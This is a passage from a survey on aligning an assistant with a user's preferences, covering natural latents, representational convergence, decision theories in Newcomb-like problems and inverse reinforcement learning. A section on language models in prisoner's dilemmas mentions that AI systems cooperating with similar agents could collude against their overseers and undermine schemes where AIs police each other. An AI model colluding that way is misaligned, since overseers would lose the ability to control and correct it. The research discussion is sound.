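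- *Mediation*: once you know Λ, neither layer tells you anything more about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either layer alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Ripeness comes close if the whole crate ripened evenly. Wentworth and Lorell's examples include the temperature of a gas in a closed container. You can measure it in any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion by examining those in a distant one.

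Suppose that the assistant's latent variable, M, also mediates between the layers. Wentworth and Lorell give a short proof that Ann can be certain that her variable is a function of M, whatever M is, if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

1. Suppose Λ is a natural latent, and fix any value of M. Since M mediates, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).
2. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are the same quantity, Λ. A quantity that is independent of itself can't vary, so Λ has exactly one value for each value of M. It is therefore a function of M.
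3. Conversely, suppose Λ is a function of every possible mediator. The assistant might have no concept of ripeness and simply remember the top layer, so that M = X₁. This counts as a mediator, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Λ must therefore be a function of X₁.
4. The assistant might equally remember only the bottom layer, so Λ must also be a function of X₂. That is redundancy.

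If the assistant's variable is also a natural latent, each variable is a function of the other, so the two concepts match one to one.

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits, and each part leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ, then anyone who knows M has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ.

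In a worked example, Carol has a biased coin and initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med = 0. The first batch determines its own majority, and the second batch nearly always has the same one. The two majorities are likely to differ only if the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03 in either direction, so roughly 6 percent of the possible coins leave real doubt about the majority, up to about a bit each. That suggests an average of 0.06 bits, and the full calculation gives 0.058.

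The bound is therefore 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits, so someone who thinks only in terms of the coin's bias can recover Carol's majority almost perfectly. The first batch leaves no uncertainty about its own majority, so, as Wentworth and Lorell point out, counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

### Whether things people value meet the conditions

The theorem assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else, so an assistant can know far more than Ann about soil or shipping. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* discusses this case, in which a mind learns from variables that people can't use. But agents often adopt a new model because it predicts better. In de Blanc's corridor, for example, three steps take the agent from the left end to the right end in the old model but not in the new one. If Ann thinks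 brown spots mean a pear will taste bad, and the assistant knows they don't, the theorem guarantees nothing about any concept that links spots to taste.

The agents must also divide the observations in the same way, because a latent that is natural for one division may not be natural for another. Ripeness is a natural latent between two layers of one crate, but not between two pears from different crates. Some divisions have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts are independent given some quantity that can be determined from either part alone.

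Many familiar quantities fail that test because you can only estimate them. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a cold bathroom, where the temperature determines both whether the mirror fogs up and whether you get goose pimples. Once you know about one sign, the other adds almost nothing about the temperature, but you can't infer the exact temperature from either. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever such a noisy latent exists, there is also a latent that each part approximately determines. One step was invalid, and a new proof followed a year later. In the bathroom, the second latent is roughly "cold enough to fog the mirror". So the concept with the guarantee can be much cruder than the one people use.

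Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Someone still has to find it by working out which of Ann's words refers to which of the assistant's internal variables.

The things people value most are harder to fit into this scheme than pears. Happiness might be a natural latent between someone's face and voice, in which case the concept would carry over even to people Ann will never meet. But if people can fake both, Ann can only use either one to infer how happy they seem. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for returning to gases, dogs and trees and very rarely taking up friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness.

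One reader of that post proposed honesty as a test. An ant trap deceives ants, but we wouldn't call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because we don't see ants as partners in communication. A superintelligent machine might see people the same way. Another reader doubted that even "chair" is a natural abstraction, since rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats may have little in common except that a person can sit on them. A comment on Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) raises the same doubt about love and humour, which may depend on how human minds work.

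*Why Care About Natural Latents?* anticipates some of this, saying that everyday concepts will probably need more complicated structures built from several natural latents. *The Plan* adds that we can learn a lot from the theory about which information a model must pass on, but much less about how to represent it.

### Do people and trained networks share concepts?

Concepts may match in practice even where no theorem guarantees it. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they could not do without already having likely meanings in mind. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026),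 the evidence for convergence between networks, and even with the human brain, is "already overwhelming". Other researchers dispute how far the similarity goes and where it comes from.

To measure it, researchers give two networks the same items, such as photographs and their captions. Each network turns an item into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. For each item, they find the k nearest other items in each network and count how many appear on both lists. Two unrelated networks would share a fraction k/(n − 1) of these neighbours on average, where n is the number of items. With ten neighbours and 1,001 items, that is 1 percent.

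Other measures compare the similarities among all the items at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that these global scores rise by chance when networks use longer lists of numbers. Deeper networks also gain an unfair advantage, because researchers usually search all pairs of layers and report the best match. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the items in one network, so that photographs no longer went with their captions, and repeated the whole search many times. When they counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced, most of the global convergence disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

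You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison is confounded, because the global measures also depended on distances or similar quantities. They built a global measure that doesn't require distances to match. In each network, they joined all the items with the shortest possible set of links, then counted the links that both networks shared. This agreement survived the correction and generally grew with the capacity of the models. When they also required the distances to match, agreement fell and its growth levelled off, both between neighbours and globally. If human concepts behave the same way, an assistant might learn which pears Ann would group together more easily than how bad a bruise has to be before she throws a pear out.

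Similar networks need not have learned the same thing about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). It attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. These scores come from one of the global measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction, so the exact gap may mean little. The paper also found that the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on problems where the models' reasoning failed. Two assistants could therefore represent Ann's request similarly and still reason differently about how to fulfil it.

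Another plausible explanation is that models agree because they learn from shared human data. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models copy people's compressed model of the world rather than the world itself. This would partly help an assistant, which needs Ann's concept of a pear more than a physicist's. But if models agree because of human text, their agreement is weak evidence about a machine that learns mainly from sensors or its own experiments. Such a machine could predict just as well with other concepts, since several sets of latent variables can fit the same observations equally well. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) looks for conditions, such as a bias towards simple functions, under which networks might still recover the true variables.

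In direct comparisons, the representations in language models partly match those in people. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that they agree with human behaviour and brain activity in several domains, though it remains unclear which design choices cause this. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) used magnetic recordings of brain activity from people telling and hearing stories. Larger models came closer to the meanings that speakers and listeners shared, but only partly captured the social and emotional dimensions of meaning. The concepts of friendship and kindness presumably depend on those dimensions far more than the concept of a pear does.

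## How decisions are modelled, and what that changes

An assistant that shares Ann's ranking and knows what she means by "ripe" still needs a *decision theory*, a rule for turning beliefs and utilities into acts. The main decision theories recommend the same acts in most situations, but they can differ when an act is evidence for something it does not cause. The difference matters because the assistant's choices depend on its own decision theory, and what it can infer from Ann's choices depends on hers.

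### Two boxes and three theories

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right in 99 percent of earlier cases has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that you would take that box alone.

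MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the competing theories as different expectations of the utility U. Let D be the decision and o whatever the agent has observed beforehand. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) picks the act d that would be the best news:

E[U | D = d, o]

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) picks the act with the best effects. The "do" is the one from Kenton's test for agents, and here it cuts the decision's ties to whatever normally causes it:

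E[U | do(D = d), o]

*Functional decision theory* (FDT) evaluates the rule D̃ that produces the decision, and supposes that every copy of the rule changes along with it:

E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

Under EDT, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. So EDT recommends taking only the opaque box.

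In CDT, the predictor has already acted, so nothing you do now changes the probability q that the million is there. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so CDT recommends taking both. FDT recommends taking one box, because a different decision rule would have led to a different prediction.

Defenders of evidential decision theory (EDT) question whether causal decision theory (CDT) is rational, since its followers end up with less money in Newcomb's problem. David Lewis replied that the predictor in that problem rewards irrationality, and that nobody who finds an empty box could have filled it by choosing differently.

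FDT and EDT differ in a variant where both boxes are transparent. The predictor supplies the million only if she predicts that you will leave the $1,000 behind when you see the million. Once you see the million, your choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there, so followers of either EDT or CDT take everything. The predictor usually foresees this, so they win $11,000 on average. Someone who had firmly committed to leaving the $1,000 whenever the million is there would average $990,010.

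FDT gets this result without any commitment, because its formula leaves out o. An agent using FDT chooses the best rule before taking account of what it sees, a feature known as *updatelessness*. MacDermott and colleagues show that one can add the same feature to CDT or EDT.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The table adds a version in which the other player is an exact copy of the agent.

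| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT defects against the copy because changing one machine's rule has no physical effect on the other. FDT treats the copy's rule as a logical consequence of the agent's own. But no one has a formal theory of logical causation, so, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, we cannot say how an FDT agent would learn what it needs to know. An EDT agent can learn by watching similar agents choose, and a CDT agent can learn from randomised experiments.

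### What a refusal to smoke reveals

Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. Cancer would reduce Ann's utility by 100 units. The probability of cancer is 0.4 among smokers and 0.1 among non-smokers. Ann does not know whether she has the gene, and she does not smoke. Her assistant is trying to work out u, the utility she would get from smoking.

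Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes such cases with one equation for each variable: the gene, smoking, cancer and utility. To evaluate smoking causally, one deletes the equation that determines whether Ann smokes and sets smoking to yes or no by hand. The gene stays as it was, so the probability of cancer is some number p either way. If Ann reasons causally and strictly prefers to abstain, then

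u − 100p < −100p, so u < 0.

If she reasons evidentially, she compares the cancer rates of smokers and abstainers:

u − 100 × 0.4 < −100 × 0.1, so u < 30.

An assistant that assumes causal reasoning would conclude that Ann dislikes smoking. But if she reasons evidentially, she might like it a lot. Suppose u is 20, and a test shows that she doesn't have the gene. Smoking would no longer be evidence about her risk, so she would start, but the assistant would have predicted that she would keep refusing.

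A false belief can also mislead the assistant, as it did when Ann bought a cake she thought was sugar-free. If she wrongly thinks that smoking causes the whole difference in cancer rates, causal reasoning also gives u < 30. A single refusal could therefore come from a dislike of smoking, evidential reasoning or a false belief about cancer.

The example is artificial, and a well-known reply, the *tickle defence*, is that it misapplies EDT. The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge, and Ann can notice whether she feels that urge before she decides. Among people with the same urge, those who smoke are no more likely to have the gene than those who don't. Her decision then gives her no further evidence about her risk of cancer, and EDT also implies that u < 0.

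The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that EDT and CDT always lead to the same behaviour. Oesterheld (2019) disagrees in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, citing arguments by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. The defence works only to the extent that Ann can observe her own motives. If the gene influenced her decision in a way she couldn't notice, her choice would still be evidence about it.

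### An agent inside the world it models

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) holds that somebody could face Newcomb's problem, which some philosophers doubt. Software makes such situations easier to create, because other people can copy an AI system or inspect its code. If thousands of households used copies of Ann's assistant, a shop could experiment on one copy to learn what prices the others would accept, and set its prices accordingly.

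In the standard model of reinforcement learning, an agent sends actions to an environment and gets observations back, but its own workings lie outside that environment. Hutter's AIXI is built the same way. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is simulating them. A real machine, however, runs on hardware that events in the world can damage or alter. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this situation *embedded agency*. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models it by treating the environment as a universal computer that also runs the agent.

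AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers. Its hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains another AIXI, and it is not guaranteed to learn to predict such a world.

The most direct repair is to let AIXI predict its own actions along with its observations, as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the result *joint AIXI* and show that its predictions can fail even in a trivial environment where each observation repeats the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct observation never settles near 1. These sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to sum to 1 lets it learn every deterministic environment. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem.

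*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a general theory. The agent has hypotheses about *universes*, and each hypothesis describes both how the agent acts and how everything else responds. The agent uses both its own actions and its observations to update its beliefs.

A prisoner's dilemma shows what this changes. In their version, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 1 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose the agent considers four universes:

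| The agent | The other player | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 0.45 |
| defects | defects | 0.45 |
| cooperates | defects | 0.05 |
| defects | cooperates | 0.05 |

If the agent cooperates, it can rule out both universes in which it defects. The probability that the other player cooperates is then 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. By the same reasoning, defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so the agent cooperates. An agent that kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world would assign probability 0.5 to the other player cooperating, whatever it did itself. Cooperating would then be worth 1 and defecting 2.

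Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity between an agent's policy π and its environment ν by comparing their joint probability with what it would be if they were independent:

S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν))]

For the universe in which both players cooperate, this is log₂ [0.45 / (0.5 × 0.5)] = 0.85 bits. An agent that favours short descriptions expects from the start that others will be somewhat similar to it, because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs.

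This way of choosing is a form of EDT. Meulemans and colleagues prefer it to CDT because it allows more cooperation and fits current AI models. A language model estimates what comes next given everything so far, including its own earlier output. CDT requires the probabilities of outcomes under an intervention (the "do" operator), which are not easy to get from such estimates.

The agent's predictions converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the actual universe. This condition is hard to satisfy when the universe contains other agents who are predicting the agent in turn. Adding the first agent's policy to the second agent's hypotheses may change the second agent's best policy, and the new policy may be missing from the first agent's hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor exists that can handle universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Like AIXI, this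 predictor is an ideal, and its predictions converge only for what the agent actually experiences, so an agent that always cooperates could remain wrong about what would happen if it defected.

### What reinforcement learners settle on

Practical learners are much simpler. Many of them estimate how much reward each act brings and mostly choose the act with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such learners in environments where the rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its acts.

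In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box. Taking one box pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 5 + 10p. The average reward of the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But whenever the learner compares the two acts, taking both pays 5 more. If it keeps exploring and settles on a policy at all, it ends up taking both boxes and earning 5.

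Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly picks the act that looks best, it can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one whose acts are all optimal given that the agent follows it. A learner that stops exploring early might still keep taking only one box.

The result depends on whether the predictor reads the policy or guesses the individual act. If she guesses the act with a fixed accuracy, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. A learner would see that taking only one box is followed by more money, and would learn to do that.

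Some learners never settle on a policy. In the problem called Death in Damascus, you choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he predicts you will be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose by tossing a fair coin. A learner that almost always takes the option it currently rates highest cannot follow that policy, so its preferred city keeps changing.

Learners that choose more randomly can do better. Bell and colleagues raised the value of meeting Death in Aleppo from 0 to 5, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. They tested many schedules for reducing a learner's randomness, each with at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 steps. The learner reliably found the best policy if its randomness fell slowly enough. But they also constructed a problem in which this kind of learner provably cannot converge. Both kinds of learner seemed to cycle without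 end in a game of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent copied the learner's probabilities and the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning.

Ordinary products have some of these features. Self-driving cars that always drive carefully invite other drivers to cut in, so a trial in which nobody can tell how a car will drive may overstate the benefits of careful driving. Bell and colleagues also mention viewers who skip a cat video they would enjoy because it would fill their recommendations with cats. Ann might likewise decide not to order cake one day if she expects that a single order would make the assistant keep suggesting it. Her choice would then be partly a response to the assistant's policy, and the assistant would be wrong to infer that she didn't want cake that day.

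In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares whole policies. It uses *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which an agent can hold a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

In their Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque one $10 or nothing. For a predictor with accuracy α, the average reward is

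10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p),

which rises with p when α is above 0.55. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, as it should. It had no need to learn this, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Any agent that compared policies with the same information would have done equally well, so the experiment says little about the value of planning for the worst case.

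Another of their experiments tests that more directly, though without a predictor. An agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one that pays out 70 percent of the time and one that pays out 30 percent of the time. In risky worlds, the better-paying machine occasionally costs the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents start with a fixed probability. *Regret* is how much less an agent earns than one with full knowledge would expect to earn.

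| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Caution helped a great deal when the Bayesian agent's expectations were badly wrong. When they were right and most worlds were safe, the cautious agent's regret was about a hundred times higher.

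### Whose decision theory a trained system follows

Engineers rarely choose a decision theory explicitly, but their other choices can determine one, such as whether a learner assigns values to single acts or to whole policies. Bell and colleagues' learners assign values to single acts and end up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In earlier work they cite, learners that assign values to whole policies usually converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

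It also matters who evaluates the acts, and when. Oesterheld considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer. After an act a and an observation o, the overseer can compute the score evidentially, as E[U | a, o], or causally, as E[U | do(a), o]. The agent can also reason evidentially or causally about how to get a high score, so the system contains two decision theories, which may conflict.

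Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, the overseer sees which boxes the agent takes but never sees the money. An evidential overseer gives 900,000 points for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even a causal agent will then take one box, because its choice causes the score. If the overseer counts the money instead, the score depends on what was in the boxes. A causal agent regards the contents as already fixed and takes both boxes, while an evidential agent takes one.

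Oesterheld proves that this holds generally. The overseer's decision theory prevails if the overseer judges by the act alone, and the agent's prevails if the overseer observes the result so well that the act adds no information. So if Ann rates each proposed order before it goes out, the assistant will follow her way of reasoning, but if she rates it after unpacking the groceries, the assistant will follow its own. Ratings given in advance are less accurate, however, and may slow learning. When the overseer relies on both the act and the result, designers have to get both decision theories right. The proof covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and does not establish which decision theory actual learning algorithms follow.

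Language models differ in this respect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma and gave them a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similar the other player was. They sampled each decision ten times. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the score rose, six models switched from always defecting to always cooperating, somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent, and in its reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as CDT does. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent, seven times out of ten, but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

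Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, which left them to guess what it would do otherwise. Most assumed that it would defect, and a few that it would do the opposite of whatever they did. With the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues use, cooperation has the higher expected payoff when the score is above 50 percent under the first assumption and above 75 percent under the second. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise, so a shop's negotiating agent might win concessions from Ann's assistant just by claiming to be similar.

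According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models tend to view EDT more favourably. This tendency could help assistants cooperate on behalf of the people they serve, but it could also undermine safety schemes in which AI systems police each other. Several of these schemes depend on each system having a reason to act against the others. MacDermott and colleagues warn that agents that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma could collude against their overseers.

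## Inferring preferences from behaviour

Ann's assistant can use *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) to try to infer her rewards from the record of her purchases. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function and an environment, whereas IRL takes the policy and environment as given and looks for the reward function that the policy optimizes. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, but economists had worked on a closely related problem since the 1980s, as Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

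If the assistant only had to do what Ann does, it could copy her policy. It needs to know her rewards when circumstances change and it has no behaviour to copy. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so economists had little data on how Danes would behave under a lower tax. They inferred car owners' preferences from behaviour under the high tax and used those preferences to predict the effects of other tax rates. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

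### Three models of the person

To infer rewards from behaviour, an algorithm needs a model of how rewards produce behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that most algorithms use one of three such models. In the first two, Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on.

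- An *optimal* person takes only actions with the highest Q*.
- A *Boltzmann-rational* person takes better actions more often, with probability P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b)). The positive number β sets how reliably she picks the better action.
- A person who maximises *causal entropy* likes reward but also likes to keep her behaviour random. She maximises E[Σ_t γᵗ(r_t + αH(π(s_t)))], where the entropy H is highest when she picks among all her actions with equal probability, and α sets how much this counts.

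Suppose Ann chooses cake over fruit eight times out of ten. Under the optimal model, she must be indifferent between them. Under the Boltzmann model, odds of four to one mean that β times the difference in value is log 4, so if β = 1, cake is worth about 1.39 more to her than fruit.

The entropy model matches the Boltzmann model for a single choice but can differ when one choice leads to another. Suppose one shop sells a single snack worth 1 to Ann, and another sells three snacks worth 0.9 each. With β = 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational Ann visits the first shop 52 percent of the time, because its best snack is slightly better. Under the entropy model with α = 1, the second shop is worth log(3 × exp(0.9)) ≈ 2 and the first is worth 1, so Ann visits the second shop 73 percent of the time. An observer who sees her favour the second shop will therefore draw different conclusions about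 its snacks under the two models. Skalse and Abate suggest that the entropy model is worth taking seriously because someone with limited reasoning ability may avoid plans that fail after a single mistake. Such a person may take a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several changes.

People interpret the same formula in different ways. Economists usually assume that a person always picks the best option, but that her rewards vary from day to day in ways an observer can't see. An observer can't tell from Ann's purchases whether she wanted fruit on the two days she took it, as this interpretation implies, or made two mistakes, as the Boltzmann interpretation implies.

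### Any reward fits any behaviour

People also make systematic mistakes, which none of the three models includes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore leaves the model of the person open. It describes a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows Ann's policy π has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what Ann would do in every possible situation, to separate the problem from a shortage of data.

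Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy π. The proof uses a planner p that produces π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π for every R.

Suppose Ann's policy is to choose fruit when she orders a week ahead and cake when at the counter. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to each of these actions and 0 to all others. Three extreme pairs then fit her policy perfectly.

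| Planner | Reward function | What Ann wants | What a loyal assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | nothing | anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | exactly what she does | order fruit in advance and hand her cake at the counter |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | the opposite of what she does | order cake in advance and hand her fruit at the counter |

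Most people would say instead that Ann wants fruit and sometimes gives in to temptation. That pair of reward and planner also fits her behaviour, but so does the reversed pair, in which she wants to avoid fruit and her planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given.

Other ambiguities in IRL are milder. Doubling all of Ann's rewards does not change her preferences, and some other ambiguities disappear once an observer has watched a person act optimally in enough different environments. More observation does not resolve this ambiguity, because the observer already knows everything Ann would do.

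An assistant can't protect itself by choosing a cautious compromise. Let Reg(π, R) be the regret of a policy π, its shortfall from the best policy, when the reward function is R. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that for any policy π the assistant might follow,

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R).

Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it would by making the worst mistake it could. Suppose the assistant plans one snack a day for Ann for seven days, and either fruit is worth 1 to her and cake −1, or the other way round. If it picks fruit on k days, it loses 2(7 − k) compared with the best plan in the first case and 2k in the second. These losses add up to 14, which is what the worst plan would lose in either case, so one of them must be at least 7. The same argument works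 for any reward function and its negative.

### Why simplicity does not help

The three extreme pairs look contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. They then argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a pair (p, R) that fits Ann's policy can recover the policy by applying p to R, which takes very little extra code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
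2. Anyone who has the policy can build each of the extreme pairs with very little extra code. For example, R_π only has to check whether an action is the one the policy prescribes. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A reasonable pair needs more information, because it has to specify which of Ann's choices are mistakes and how serious they are.

The first two steps are close to a proof, as long as nobody designs the programming language to make one particular pair short, but the third is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The influence seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that treats this influence as a bias has to specify its size for each product, and perhaps for each person.

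Mirror images remain a problem even if the conjecture is false. "Ann wants fruit and sometimes gives in" and its reverse differ by two minus signs, so they are almost equally complex. Orseau and colleagues avoided this problem in their test for agents by fixing the planner in advance.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting the time a program takes to run doesn't rule out the extreme pairs. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is 0 everywhere, and limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the greedy one. Armstrong and Mindermann expect that requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would also fail, because other contrived pairs would satisfy any required split.

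They conclude that observed behaviour alone can't show which actions are errors and which reflect preferences, so an IRL algorithm also needs a *normative assumption* about which are which. They compare this with Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Suppose a designer makes such an assumption by treating Ann as Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and Abate work out what remains ambiguous about her preferences if the assumption is correct, and how inaccurate the inferred preferences can be if it is slightly wrong.

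Under both the Boltzmann model and the entropy model, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when one can turn one into the other by two kinds of change. *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and replaces the reward for a step from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Potential shaping* moves reward to earlier or later steps. *S′-redistribution* changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average the same. Neither affects the ranking of policies, so not knowing which of these reward functions is the true one does no harm while the environment and the discount factor stay the same. An optimal policy reveals less about the reward function. For example, if Ann can always choose among cake, fruit and yoghurt and always takes cake, her behaviour doesn't show whether she prefers fruit to yoghurt.

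Some errors in the model are harmless. Using the wrong β only scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes for a similar model. The Boltzmann model still identifies the best policy for people who do not follow its formula, provided that they take every action sometimes and the best action most often, whereas the optimal model is not robust to any error.

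That proviso is the normative assumption of the Boltzmann model. If Ann takes cake at the counter eight times in ten although fruit would be better for her, the model ranks cake first, and more such purchases will only make the assistant more confident in that ranking. The requirement that β be positive also excludes the anti-greedy planner.

A slightly wrong discount factor can do more damage. Suppose Ann can walk straight home or stop at a café on the way, and the stop is worth 2 to her. Her discount factor is 0.9, but her assistant assumes 0.95. The assistant could then infer a reward for reaching the café that is 95 too low and a reward for leaving it that is 100 too high. Under its assumed discount factor these errors cancel (−95 + 0.95 × 100 = 0), so the inferred rewards explain Ann's behaviour as well as the true ones. Under Ann's discount factor they add up to −95 + 0.9 × 100 = −5,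 which lowers the value of the stop from 2 to −3. An assistant that plans for her with these rewards and her discount factor will steer her away from a café she likes.

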